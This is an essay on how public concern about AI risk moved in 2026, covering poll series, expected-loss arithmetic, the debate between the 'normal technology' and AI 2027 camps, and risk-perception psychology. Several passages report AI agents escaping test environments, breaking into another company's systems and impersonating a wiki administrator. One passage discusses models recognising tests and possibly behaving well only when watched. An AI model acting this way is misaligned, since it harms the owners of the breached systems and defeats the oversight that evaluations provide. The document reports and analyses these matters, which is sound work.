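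One difference was that Americans had recently read about AI systems behaving dangerously. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) linked to an earlier story about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacking computers without human instructions. Then, on 16 September, the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune carried a report that OpenAI's agents had looked for weaknesses at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, two months before a major hack. OpenAI has said its agents escaped a controlled test during the summer and broke into another company's systems, without either company knowing at first.

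By then the first polls were under way. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent moderate. Respondents preferred pausing development to continuing it by 48 to 31 per cent.

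Two more polls appeared on 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern after the week's warnings. Ipsos surveyed Americans for Reuters from 17 to 20 September, and Quinnipiac published its poll on 30 September.

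### How far opinion moved after the warnings

These polls found high levels of concern, but only a few of their questions have earlier results for comparison. On those questions, opinion had barely changed.

Reuters and Ipsos had asked since March whether AI was having a positive or negative effect on society. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39 per cent said negative in September, up from 36 per cent in August. This was the highest figure in the series, as the headline implies, but the series was only six months old. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of three points. If August's sample was of similar size, the margin for the change between the two months is about four points, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of one point to a rise of seven.

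In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55 per cent in March and 53 per cent in September, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was also almost the same in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from February, and the Associated Press and NORC poll in September. This comparison is weaker because the two polls used different questions and samples.

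A warning about extinction might understandably leave these answers unchanged. A person could come to fear a future superintelligence and still expect this year's chatbots to be useful at home. Anyone who already said in February that AI was advancing too quickly could only repeat that answer in September. Quinnipiac's question about a threat to human survival was much closer to Coxon's warning, but Quinnipiac gives no earlier figure to compare it with.

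Combining results from different pollsters to fill the gap can produce almost any trend. In The Argument's poll in early summer, 27 per cent of voters thought human extinction from AI was likely. In Politico's poll in September, 37 per cent thought the risk was significant or almost certain. The ten-point difference need not mean that concern rose over those three months, because a person who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent could call it both significant and unlikely. Other pairs of polls seem to show concern falling. In March, 47 per cent of Americans told YouGov (2026) that they expected AI's effects on society to be negative. Reuters and Ipsos found a lower figure of 39 per cent in September, but they asked about the effects AI was already having.

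The timing of the polls is also a problem. Several news organisations asked about AI because it was in the news, and had not asked the same questions in a quieter month. If they poll only when the public is alarmed, they will mostly record peaks, and readers won't be able to tell how far opinion rose or how soon it settled.

The warnings might also have changed how people judged the companies without changing how they judged AI. In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders believed their own warnings about the end of humanity, while 26 per cent considered the warnings marketing. In the Reuters poll, 69 per cent had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and stronger oversight, and 55 per cent thought a slowdown would be good. Someone who already disliked AI might hear such a warning and start to support new rules, a politically important change that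 would not show up in answers to the questions about harm.

Pew next surveyed 5,273 people from 12 to 18 October, about five weeks after Coxon resigned. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026), published on 9 December, reports a rise in the share of people worried that AI is moving too fast. That would be consistent with a lasting effect from September. But negative expectations about the environment and schools also rose sharply, and young adults drove those increases. Warnings about superintelligence give people little reason to worry about electricity use or homework, so at least part of the change probably had other causes. For example, AI data centre construction was already a local issue before the November elections.

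### Warnings, incidents and capability as causes

Much of the measured rise in concern during 2026 came before Coxon resigned. Quinnipiac had found the large increase in expected harm by March, Pew had found the increase in expected job losses by June, and Gallup had found the rise on its harm question by July. The September warnings can't have caused these changes. They may have caused some later ones, but the effect seems to have been small on the questions that pollsters repeated.

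Concern about jobs more plausibly explains the earlier changes. Expectations of job loss rose in three of the four American series, and worry grew fastest among young adults, who have the most to lose from a fall in hiring. White-collar employment had also been falling for three years, though AI may or may not have been the reason. But most workers in March were not worried about their own jobs, so opinion may have followed news about AI and jobs more than personal experience.

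Steady growth in capability probably does not drive concern directly, because concern stayed level in Pew's series and fell in Gallup's and YouGov's while models were improving quickly. It can still matter indirectly. Without more capable models, there would have been no ChatGPT in 2022 and no agents able to break into another company's systems in 2026. Coxon would also have had less to warn about, and his readers less reason to believe him. There may therefore be no single cause among the three, since a new ability can lead to an incident, which makes a warning more believable.

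The number of recorded incidents also grew without a matching rise in general concern, and most people have probably never heard of most of them. One famous incident might influence opinion more than a hundred obscure ones. Annual totals count every incident equally, so they are a poor test of whether incidents change minds.

Incident counts can include warnings as well as harms. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry for Coxon's resignation, titled *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), although the resignation injured nobody. A researcher using the monitor's monthly totals to explain public opinion could therefore attribute the warning's effect to incidents. The researcher would first need to remove entries about warnings and forecasts.

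Time-series studies that link concern about AI to news coverage, model releases or incidents are hard to find. One obvious reason is that surveys rarely repeat the same question. Six yearly readings are too few for such a study. A monthly poll would be better, but with samples the size of Reuters', a real change of two points would usually be indistinguishable from random error. Detecting it reliably would take more than 5,000 respondents per survey.

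A pollster who was already interviewing people when Coxon's post appeared could do better by comparing answers from just before 8 September with answers from just after. With 1,000 people in each group, a change of five points would be detectable. The pollster would have to adjust for differences between people who answer a survey early and those who answer late. This would show the immediate effect of one event, and further interviews a month or two later could show whether it lasted.

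Separating the three causes would take many events. Researchers could run a short daily survey for several years and measure the average change in concern separately for major model releases, widely reported incidents and prominent warnings. They would need to exclude events that came close together, as happened in the spring of 2023 and again in September 2026. They should also choose the events from a list drawn up in advance, because if they looked for an event only after concern had risen, they would nearly always find one.

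## Why concern can reasonably rise before harm is recorded

Concern about AI can reasonably rise in a year when recorded harm does not, because the concern is about harm that may happen later, which records can't include. But the same reasoning could justify almost any fear, so people who rely on it should be able to say what evidence would make them less concerned.

### Expected loss over several years

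To find the expected loss over several years, we add up the yearly figures, as with the house by the river:

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of a loss in the first year, L₁ is its size, and n is the number of years. Past harm affects the sum only as evidence for estimating the probabilities and sizes.

Suppose everyday AI failures cost a country $1 billion a year, and each year there is also a 0.5 per cent chance of a disaster costing $500 billion. The expected loss over ten years is $35 billion, of which $10 billion comes from everyday failures and $25 billion from the possible disaster. If AI systems then gain a new ability that doubles the yearly chance of disaster to 1 per cent, the expected ten-year loss rises to $60 billion, but this year's recorded loss will almost certainly still be $1 billion. There is about a 90 per cent chance that ten years will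 pass without the disaster.

If the chance doubles from the third year onwards, the expected loss over two years stays at $7 billion while the ten-year figure rises from $35 billion to $55 billion. A forecast like this could justify the higher ten-year scores for AI in the World Economic Forum's survey.

Concern can also rise when the danger has not changed. If the yearly chance had been 1 per cent all along and people had only just found out, they would have the same reason to worry more.

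### How little a short safe record proves

AI has not caused a global catastrophe in the four years since ChatGPT appeared. To see how reassuring that is, call the yearly chance of a catastrophe p. The chance of getting through one year safely is then 1 − p, and the chance of getting through four is that number multiplied by itself four times, or (1 − p)⁴. If p were 53 per cent, four safe years in a row would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening. By the usual convention, the record therefore excludes yearly chances above 53 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For n years, the limit is:

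p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the yearly chance of safety is the nth root of 0.05, n safe years in a row would occur only 5 per cent of the time. Subtracting that root from 1 gives the highest yearly chance of catastrophe still consistent with the record.

| Years without a catastrophe | Yearly chances the record excludes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Above 95% |
| 4 | Above 53% |
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 30 | Above 10% |
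| 100 | Above 3% |
| 300 | Above 1% |

This doesn't mean the chance is anywhere near 53 per cent. Four safe years are too few to distinguish between the much lower figures that people actually argue about. The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate project put the chance at 20 per cent by 2100, which is about 0.3 per cent a year if spread evenly. At that rate, four safe years would have had a 99 per cent chance of happening, compared with almost 100 per cent if the sceptics were right. The four years therefore give neither side much reason to change its mind.

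The formula assumes that the chance is the same every year and that one year's outcome does not affect the next. The first assumption fits AI badly, because the systems of 2026 can do far more than those of 2023. If only the past year resembles the years ahead, the useful record is one year long and rules out only annual chances above 95 per cent. Better safeguards could equally make the coming years safer than the past four.

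The formula gives much tighter limits for common events. If people use a system a million times without a serious accident, the formula puts the chance of one at no more than about three in a million per use. More than a billion people use chatbots, so an accident that ordinary use was likely to cause would probably have happened already. However, a million safe answers about recipes are little evidence that a system can safely run a power grid. The uses also may not be independent, because every copy of a model can share a flaw that appears only in unusual situations.

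### Three sources of delay

Losses usually follow adoption, as Allianz has noted, because a system that few people rely on can do only limited damage. Adoption can take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that electricity brought few visible gains in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. AI has reached individuals much faster, and 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. But they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If that share grew from 2 to 20 per cent, losses could grow tenfold even if AI became no more dangerous per hour of use.

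It can also take years to prove a cause. Narayanan and Kapoor compare transport with social media. When a vehicle fails, investigators can usually trace the accident to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media's recommendation algorithms have done. Some AI harms will resemble car crashes, but a gradual loss of trust or a wider gap between rich and poor would be more like the effects of social media. A warning about such harms could be correct even if they never appeared in an incident count.

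Finally, successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed. If engineers repair a flaw and no attack follows, the records look the same whether the repair worked or nobody was going to attack. The PHP flaws are an exception, because attacks on unrepaired decoy servers showed that the danger was real, though not how many ordinary websites the attackers would have reached. Without such a comparison, prevention is only one possible explanation for the absence of harm, and people could offer the same explanation for any precaution.

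### When the argument excuses too much

Someone who feared Halley's Comet in 1910 could have used all the same reasoning. The feared loss was enormous, a short record without harm proved little, and any harm lay in the future.

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, mentions the comet in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. But it prefers a comparison with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought. One extrapolated the virus's rapid growth and expected a global disaster. The other thought the worst outcomes were unlikely because the world seldom changes quickly. The first school was right, and the AI Futures Project argues that people who are very uncertain about a danger should not behave as if they were certain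 of safety.

Covid-19 is a single case chosen with hindsight, so it cannot show how often such warnings come true, but it does suggest how to tell a reasonable fear from an unreasonable one. In early 2020 anyone could follow the number of infections, and if it had stopped growing, people who were worried would have had to reconsider. People concerned about AI should choose similar indicators in advance, and these must be ones that could give them reason to worry less.

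Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, checked its predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted, and later raised that figure to about 75 per cent. After publishing *AI 2027* in April 2025, the scenario's writers pushed back their expected dates for AI that can do virtually everything people can. By April 2026, faster progress in programming had led them to bring another date forward, according to Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median date for AI good enough to replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

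These indicators measure how fast AI is progressing, though, and fast progress is alarming only to someone who already believes that very capable AI would be dangerous. Whether it would be dangerous has to be judged from other evidence, such as whether AI systems try to deceive their testers and whether the testers catch them.

### Why "normal" technology would give warning

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the best-developed case for expecting AI's effects to arrive slowly and visibly. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in control. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from the development of products and from adoption, which requires people and organisations to change how they work. A sudden advance in methods need not speed up product development or adoption. Self-driving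 cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads are dangerous, and engineers could not let the cars learn freely by making them.

This slow process should also expose dangerous behaviour early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, organisations will give AI important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a system that badly misreads its instructions will fail long before it could cause a catastrophe. They treat deception by AI as a serious but manageable engineering problem, partly because testers can examine a system's internal workings.

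If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, fear of an AI catastrophe should stay modest until smaller failures point towards one. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI acts against people's intentions on a vast scale, a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle the question. New measurements did so for an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. The AI Futures Project replies that much the same doubts apply to nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider speculative. It cites two groups of skilled forecasters whose estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war differed tenfold.

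Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing policy on expected-loss calculations. They doubt the probabilities, and they argue that nobody knows whether some policies would help or hurt. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies, for example, might keep it from criminals but leave everyone dependent on the same few systems. That is a good reason not to use the calculation to choose a policy, but the expected loss still rises when a disaster becomes more likely and nothing else changes.

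The essay leaves out military AI, so its reassurance does not cover events like the Minab strike. It also does not claim that normal technology is harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power than about an AI takeover, and the causes of these harms are especially hard to prove.

### How harm could come without small precursors

Slow adoption of AI by hospitals and banks does not protect against a large cyberattack, because criminals don't have to wait for them to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this last point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), where they say the danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. They expect defenders to do well if governments invest in protecting schools, hospitals and power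 grids, but admit that governments have been slow to do so.

Adoption may also be faster than official decisions suggest. The AI Futures Project cites one study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals' involvement, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. This is weaker evidence about handing control to AI, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision herself. But it does show that people can start to depend on a system without the careful trials that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

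Deception is a more basic difficulty. Early trials provide a warning only if a system behaves in them as it would later, when more is at stake. A system that recognised tests could pass them all and misbehave afterwards, so passing would not be evidence that it was safe. Newer Claude models noticed tests more often in the UK AI Security Institute's replays, though a model can notice a test without changing its behaviour.

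Companies that develop AI can adopt their own new systems immediately, with little regulation and out of public view. The essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, they may not stay gradual. AI that sped up AI research could shorten the time between a harmless failure and a serious one.

The events of 2026 partly support Narayanan and Kapoor, because small AI failures did provide warnings. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counts three major incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and took unauthorised actions. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it to work together on tasks and impersonated its administrator. But OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public did, so the warning reached the public late.

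### What each view predicts

The two camps agree more about the near future than the titles of their work suggest. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), they jointly predicted that AI could outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also expected that in early 2029 most people would still have jobs and AI would be unable to discover new science independently. AI's proofs of major open problems in mathematics in 2026 already cast doubt on the forecast about scientific discovery. However, proofs don't require clinical trials or factories, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delays.

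Their predictions differ much more about what happens once AI does most of the work of AI research.

| Question | "Normal technology" view | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI replace human AI researchers? | People remain essential for work that is hard to specify | Probably able to in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Will AI surpass people at most work? | Many jobs where people do better for at least 50 years | More likely than not within about a decade |
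| Will AI far outperform trained people at forecasting and persuasion? | No | Probably some room for improvement beyond the best people |
| Can people control very capable AI? | Yes, with many layers of protection | Not reliably, unless its goals match theirs |

The 2027 date comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which relies heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to three times the old rate. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and withheld the evidence METR had found most useful, shortly before selling shares to the public. The estimate may be right, but outsiders cannot check it.

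Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, propose a more open indicator, in which AI agents carry out long research projects without a fixed answer and experts review the resulting papers. The reviewers rejected the first batch, and the team plans to repeat the test as models improve. A run of acceptances would be a reason for more concern about runaway progress, and continued rejections a reason for less.

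In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says his framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, breaks the pattern of gradual change. He wrote in September that people could lose control if that process ran without human involvement, and that regulators should focus on preventing it.

If AI companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project's forecast will have been wrong, and concern that rests on it should fall. A deliberate slowdown would make this test inconclusive, because nobody could be sure whether the forecast had been wrong or the precaution had worked. Recorded harm in 2027 is unlikely to settle the argument, since a year with little harm would be consistent with both views.

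## How psychology and news coverage raise fear, and what experiments show

A forecast of future harm can justify concern about AI, but few people form their views by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. They also react to how a danger feels, what people around them think of it and how often it is in the news. These influences can raise concern whether or not the danger is real, so showing that one of them raised concern doesn't show that the concern is mistaken.

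### Dread, the unknown and accidents as signals

From the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as how new they were and whether one accident could kill many people. Slovic (1987) explains in *Perception of risk* that most of these ratings fall along two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, deadly and potentially catastrophic, and unfamiliarity is high for those that are new, hard to observe or poorly understood by science. The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier people judged it and the more regulation they wanted. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, as did a group of students. Experts, whose rankings followed yearly deaths more closely, ranked it 20th.

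An AI system that escaped human control would have nearly all these qualities, while a wrong figure from an accounting program, a far more common problem, has almost none of them. Slovic's model therefore predicts that people will fear AI more than its recorded death toll would suggest.

Slovic also argued that people treat an accident as a signal of what may follow. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause far more alarm, because it suggests that nobody has the system under control.

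Such a reaction can be reasonable. Suppose two equally credible estimates put a new technology's yearly chance of an accident at 0.1 per cent and 10 per cent. The average is about 5 per cent. If an accident happens in the first year, the higher estimate becomes a hundred times more credible than the lower one, and the average almost doubles to 9.9 per cent. One more train crash would hardly change estimates of the risk of rail accidents, because railways already have a long record.

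Slovic's two dimensions have mostly held up. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) found that ratings of catastrophic impact, fatal consequences and dread still go together, as do ratings of how much is unknown to the public and to scientists. For half the risks, however, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third dimension. That could matter for AI, since loss of control is central to the worst scenarios and may worry people separately from the number of possible deaths.

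*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) applied this approach to AI. About 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts judged 71 statements about what AI might do. On average, the public rated the risk at 34.7 per cent and the experts rated it at 19.3 per cent. These figures are positions on a rating scale, not probabilities, so they can't be compared with forecasts of catastrophe. The experts also saw more benefit. Earlier research on other technologies found that people who considered one useful also tended to judge it safer, so part of the gap in perceived risk may come from the gap in perceived benefit.

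Other surveys point to influences outside Slovic's two dimensions. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found that Americans' concern varied with their trust in science, their experience of chatbots and their general preference for caution over unrestricted innovation. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) also identified familiarity and trust as important, but found little systematic research on how people come to see AI as risky.

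### How concern grows as news travels

The radiation released at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the plant's owner and increased opposition to nuclear power. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain how an accident that did so little direct harm could have such large effects.

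In their account, scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends act as "amplification stations". Each receives news of an event, keeps part of it, interprets it and passes on a new version. People then protest, stop buying a product or demand new laws. Those reactions cause further harm, which becomes news and can start the process again. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, French producers at first welcomed their rival's trouble, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, fell by more than a quarter.

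Kasperson and colleagues expected concern to grow with the volume, drama and symbolism of news coverage, and with the amount of open disagreement. When experts argue, the public may conclude that nobody understands the danger, so a scientist who rebuts a warning about AI could increase the concern she wants to calm. Kasperson and colleagues also listed events likely to act as strong signals, including a resignation "in conscience", which suggests that managers are hiding the risks. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 fits that description closely.

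Risk rankings can add to the concern they measure. An insurer's staff might read about AI and rank it highly, newspapers report the ranking, and next year's respondents read the reports. Concern could rise this way for several years without a new accident. The people and organizations that pass on information about a risk can also reduce the attention it gets. Kasperson and colleagues give smoking and indoor radon as examples of serious hazards that attracted little public interest, and a gradual fall in junior hiring because of AI could also go largely unnoticed.

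Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested how information about risk changes as people pass it on. They gave people balanced information about a topic that inspires either high or low dread, then had each person pass a message to the next along a chain. The messages became more negative along the way, especially on the high-dread topic. Showing the original balanced text to people later in the chain did not correct the bias. The experiment did not concern AI, but the result suggests that readers' accounts of a balanced article may become more negative as they spread.

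Not all news about AI is alarming. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that journalists too often present a choice between utopia and doom. *Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis of three leading American newspapers, found a mostly cautious tone and more attention to everyday uses than to speculative futures. Coverage was more positive when only a tool's developers or vendors discussed it. The analysis is better evidence than Freethink's commentary, but it covers only three elite newspapers, and many people get their AI news from headlines, videos and social media.

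### When people rely on each other's opinions

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe how the availability heuristic can spread a belief through a society. This heuristic is a mental shortcut by which people judge how likely something is from how easily an example comes to mind. Someone expresses a fear, others repeat it, and each repetition makes examples easier to recall and the fear more plausible.

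People may adopt a view because they think others know more, a pattern called an informational cascade. Suppose people announce in turn whether a technology is dangerous. Each has a private clue that is right two times in three, and relies on it when the other evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two people agree, the third should join them even if her own clue points the other way, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after her faces the same choice, so no announcement after the first two adds information. If the first two are wrong, everyone after them can be wrong too.

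The first two people are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. If they disagree, their clues cancel out and the process restarts with the next pair. The crowd therefore settles on the right answer four times in five, which is better than one person's clue, but a thousand people who pooled their clues would almost never be wrong. Agreement between expert panels on AI has the same weakness, because their members follow much of the same news.

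People may also repeat a belief to win approval or avoid criticism, which Kuran and Sunstein call a reputational cascade. They imagine a resident of Love Canal, an American neighbourhood built beside buried chemical waste, who thinks her neighbours are overreacting. At first she can share her doubts, but as fewer people and newspapers express scepticism, she begins to wonder whether she has missed something obvious, and eventually she joins in.

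The same process can keep concern too low. When worried people stay silent because they don't want to look foolish, their colleagues see only calm and stay silent too. If AI developers did express more fear in private than in public, as Coxon said, social pressure had been hiding their concern.

Cascades should produce sudden jumps followed by long periods of little change, a pattern similar to the Pew Research Center's results since 2022. But a sudden change could also mean that ChatGPT gave millions of people new information at the same time. The later split between American liberals and conservatives fits what Kuran and Sunstein call local cascades, which spread within one group but not beyond it. To tell a cascade from ordinary learning, researchers would need to know whom people had listened to and what they believed beforehand, which repeated national polls don't record.

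### Why distance in time might matter

Psychological distance could help explain why the World Economic Forum's panel ranked AI so much higher over ten years than over two. In *Temporal Construal* (2003), Trope and Liberman proposed that people picture near events in detail and distant ones by their general meaning, and judge them by the features they picture. For example, people would think of looking at a classmate's answers as "peeking at my neighbor's exam" when the exam is near and as "cheating" when it is far off, so the same act should seem worse when it is further in the future.

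A respondent might picture AI two years ahead as a clumsy chatbot or a delayed software project, but ten years ahead only as machines more capable than people. If that general idea frightens her more than the details do, she will rate the risk higher at ten years than at two. She may also be overconfident, because she no longer thinks of the practical obstacles that could make her forecast wrong. But another respondent might associate AI in general with new cures for disease, and distance should then make AI seem better. The theory can therefore fit either result unless researchers first find out what people picture.

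Its first step has also failed a large test. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, repeated classic experiments in 78 laboratories. In the experiment on time, 2,941 people thought about everyday actions in the near or distant future and chose descriptions that stressed either the purpose of each action or the steps involved. The difference between the two groups was 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original experiment. A difference of 0.08 means that a random person from the distant group would think more abstractly than one from the near group about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for a difference of 0.92 and 50 per cent for no difference at all.

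The participants in Calderon and colleagues' experiments had an average age of 22 and judged everyday actions, not global risks, so distance could still affect how people think about AI. But such a small effect is a poor explanation for a climb of 25 places in the rankings.

Climate campaigners have often tried to make a distant danger feel closer. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a study of hikers affected by wildfires, reports little evidence that this alone changes behaviour.

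### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harm?

In 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, argues that the larger a danger's possible harm, the less likely it needs to be to deserve serious attention. The editors also claimed that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harm, and experiments can test part of that claim.

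Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI could do. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

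Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by about as much if one person in four moved up a full point. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of present harms, such as bias and misinformation.

| Rating of AI's present harms | First measurement | Third experiment |
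|---|---|---|
| Capability of AI to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |

If extinction headlines were a distraction, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, and that drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. It did not recur in the larger third experiment. The first rise, of 0.18 points, was the only change that was significant after the correction.

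The third experiment found no significant change, but it could have missed a small distraction effect. Its published figures imply that ratings of likelihood and impact are each unlikely to have fallen by more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scales.

The ratings also don't force people to choose between dangers. A respondent can give every danger a ten, but newspapers have limited space and research funders have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Answering that would require evidence from budgets, legislation and news coverage.

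### Other experiments on warnings and hands-on use

Political messages about jobs can change what people want from government. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned people to read one of three invented political statements about AI and automation, or to a control group. In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene.

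| Statement | Change in share wanting intervention | Change in share mentioning job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points |

The balanced statement included promises of both benefits and protection for workers, yet it moved people in the same direction as the pessimistic one. Bad possibilities may influence people more than good ones, even when a text covers both.

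Far fewer participants acted than expressed concern. About 43 per cent said they would sign a petition on Change.org, but only about 3 per cent did, so judging public alarm by stated intentions would greatly overestimate how many people were ready to take even an easy step. More than half of the signatures went to a balanced petition.

A live event produced a much larger change in opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compared the answers 89 people gave before and after attending a talk and discussion at Harvard University. Their median estimate of the chance that AI, developed without restraint, would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Views changed most among people who had known little about the subject and hardly at all among experts.

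That pattern could mean newcomers learned something, or that they had weaker opinions and were easier to persuade. The event had no comparison group. People who choose to attend such a talk may be unusually open to its message, and some may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) avoided part of this problem by randomly assigning AI experts to read one of three warnings or a magazine article on AI that didn't mention existential risk. Without a neutral article, researchers can't separate the effect of a warning from the effect of spending time thinking about AI.

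There is less evidence on hands-on use. *Substance or Spectacle?*, an analysis of Pew data, found that nearly three in four American workers were concerned about AI's effect on workers in general, but only one in three were concerned for themselves. Heavy users of AI were about as concerned for workers in general, but more likely to be concerned about their own jobs. Using AI may have shown them that it could do their work. But they weren't randomly assigned to use it, so people in occupations exposed to AI may also both use it more and have better reasons to worry.

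A randomised study by Anelli and colleagues, described by Battiston and colleagues, comes closer to separating these explanations. The researchers showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos changed workers' support for policies that restrict technology, such as a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. However, watching a demonstration is different from using a system for months and discovering its mistakes.

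Experiments that randomly assign people to read about a real AI accident are harder to find. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about present harms come closest, but they covered several problems at once. Researchers could test Slovic's idea of signals by describing the same number of injuries from a familiar machine and from an AI system, then measuring how many further accidents people expect.

The experiments also provide little evidence about whether changes last. Hoes and Gilardi report no later round of questions, Battiston and colleagues measured opinions within the same survey, and the Harvard study compared answers before and after one event. People might forget a warning within days, or repeated warnings might have a larger effect than five headlines. Many people in the control groups had also been reading about AI for a year or more, which would make the measured effects smaller. Asking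 the same participants again a month later would show whether the changes had lasted.

### Who gains from raising or calming fear

Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs", whose motives may be selfish, sincere or both. One of their examples is suicide hotlines that encourage news stories about a rise in suicides at Christmas, when Americans are more willing to donate. No such rise occurs, but the hotlines exist to save lives, and the donations may save more people than the publicity harms.

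Dramatic stories bring readers to news organisations and customers to insurers. AI companies have mixed incentives. A warning that AI could end humanity may attract investors because it suggests that the product is extraordinarily powerful, but it also gives governments a reason to regulate the company and customers a reason to hesitate.

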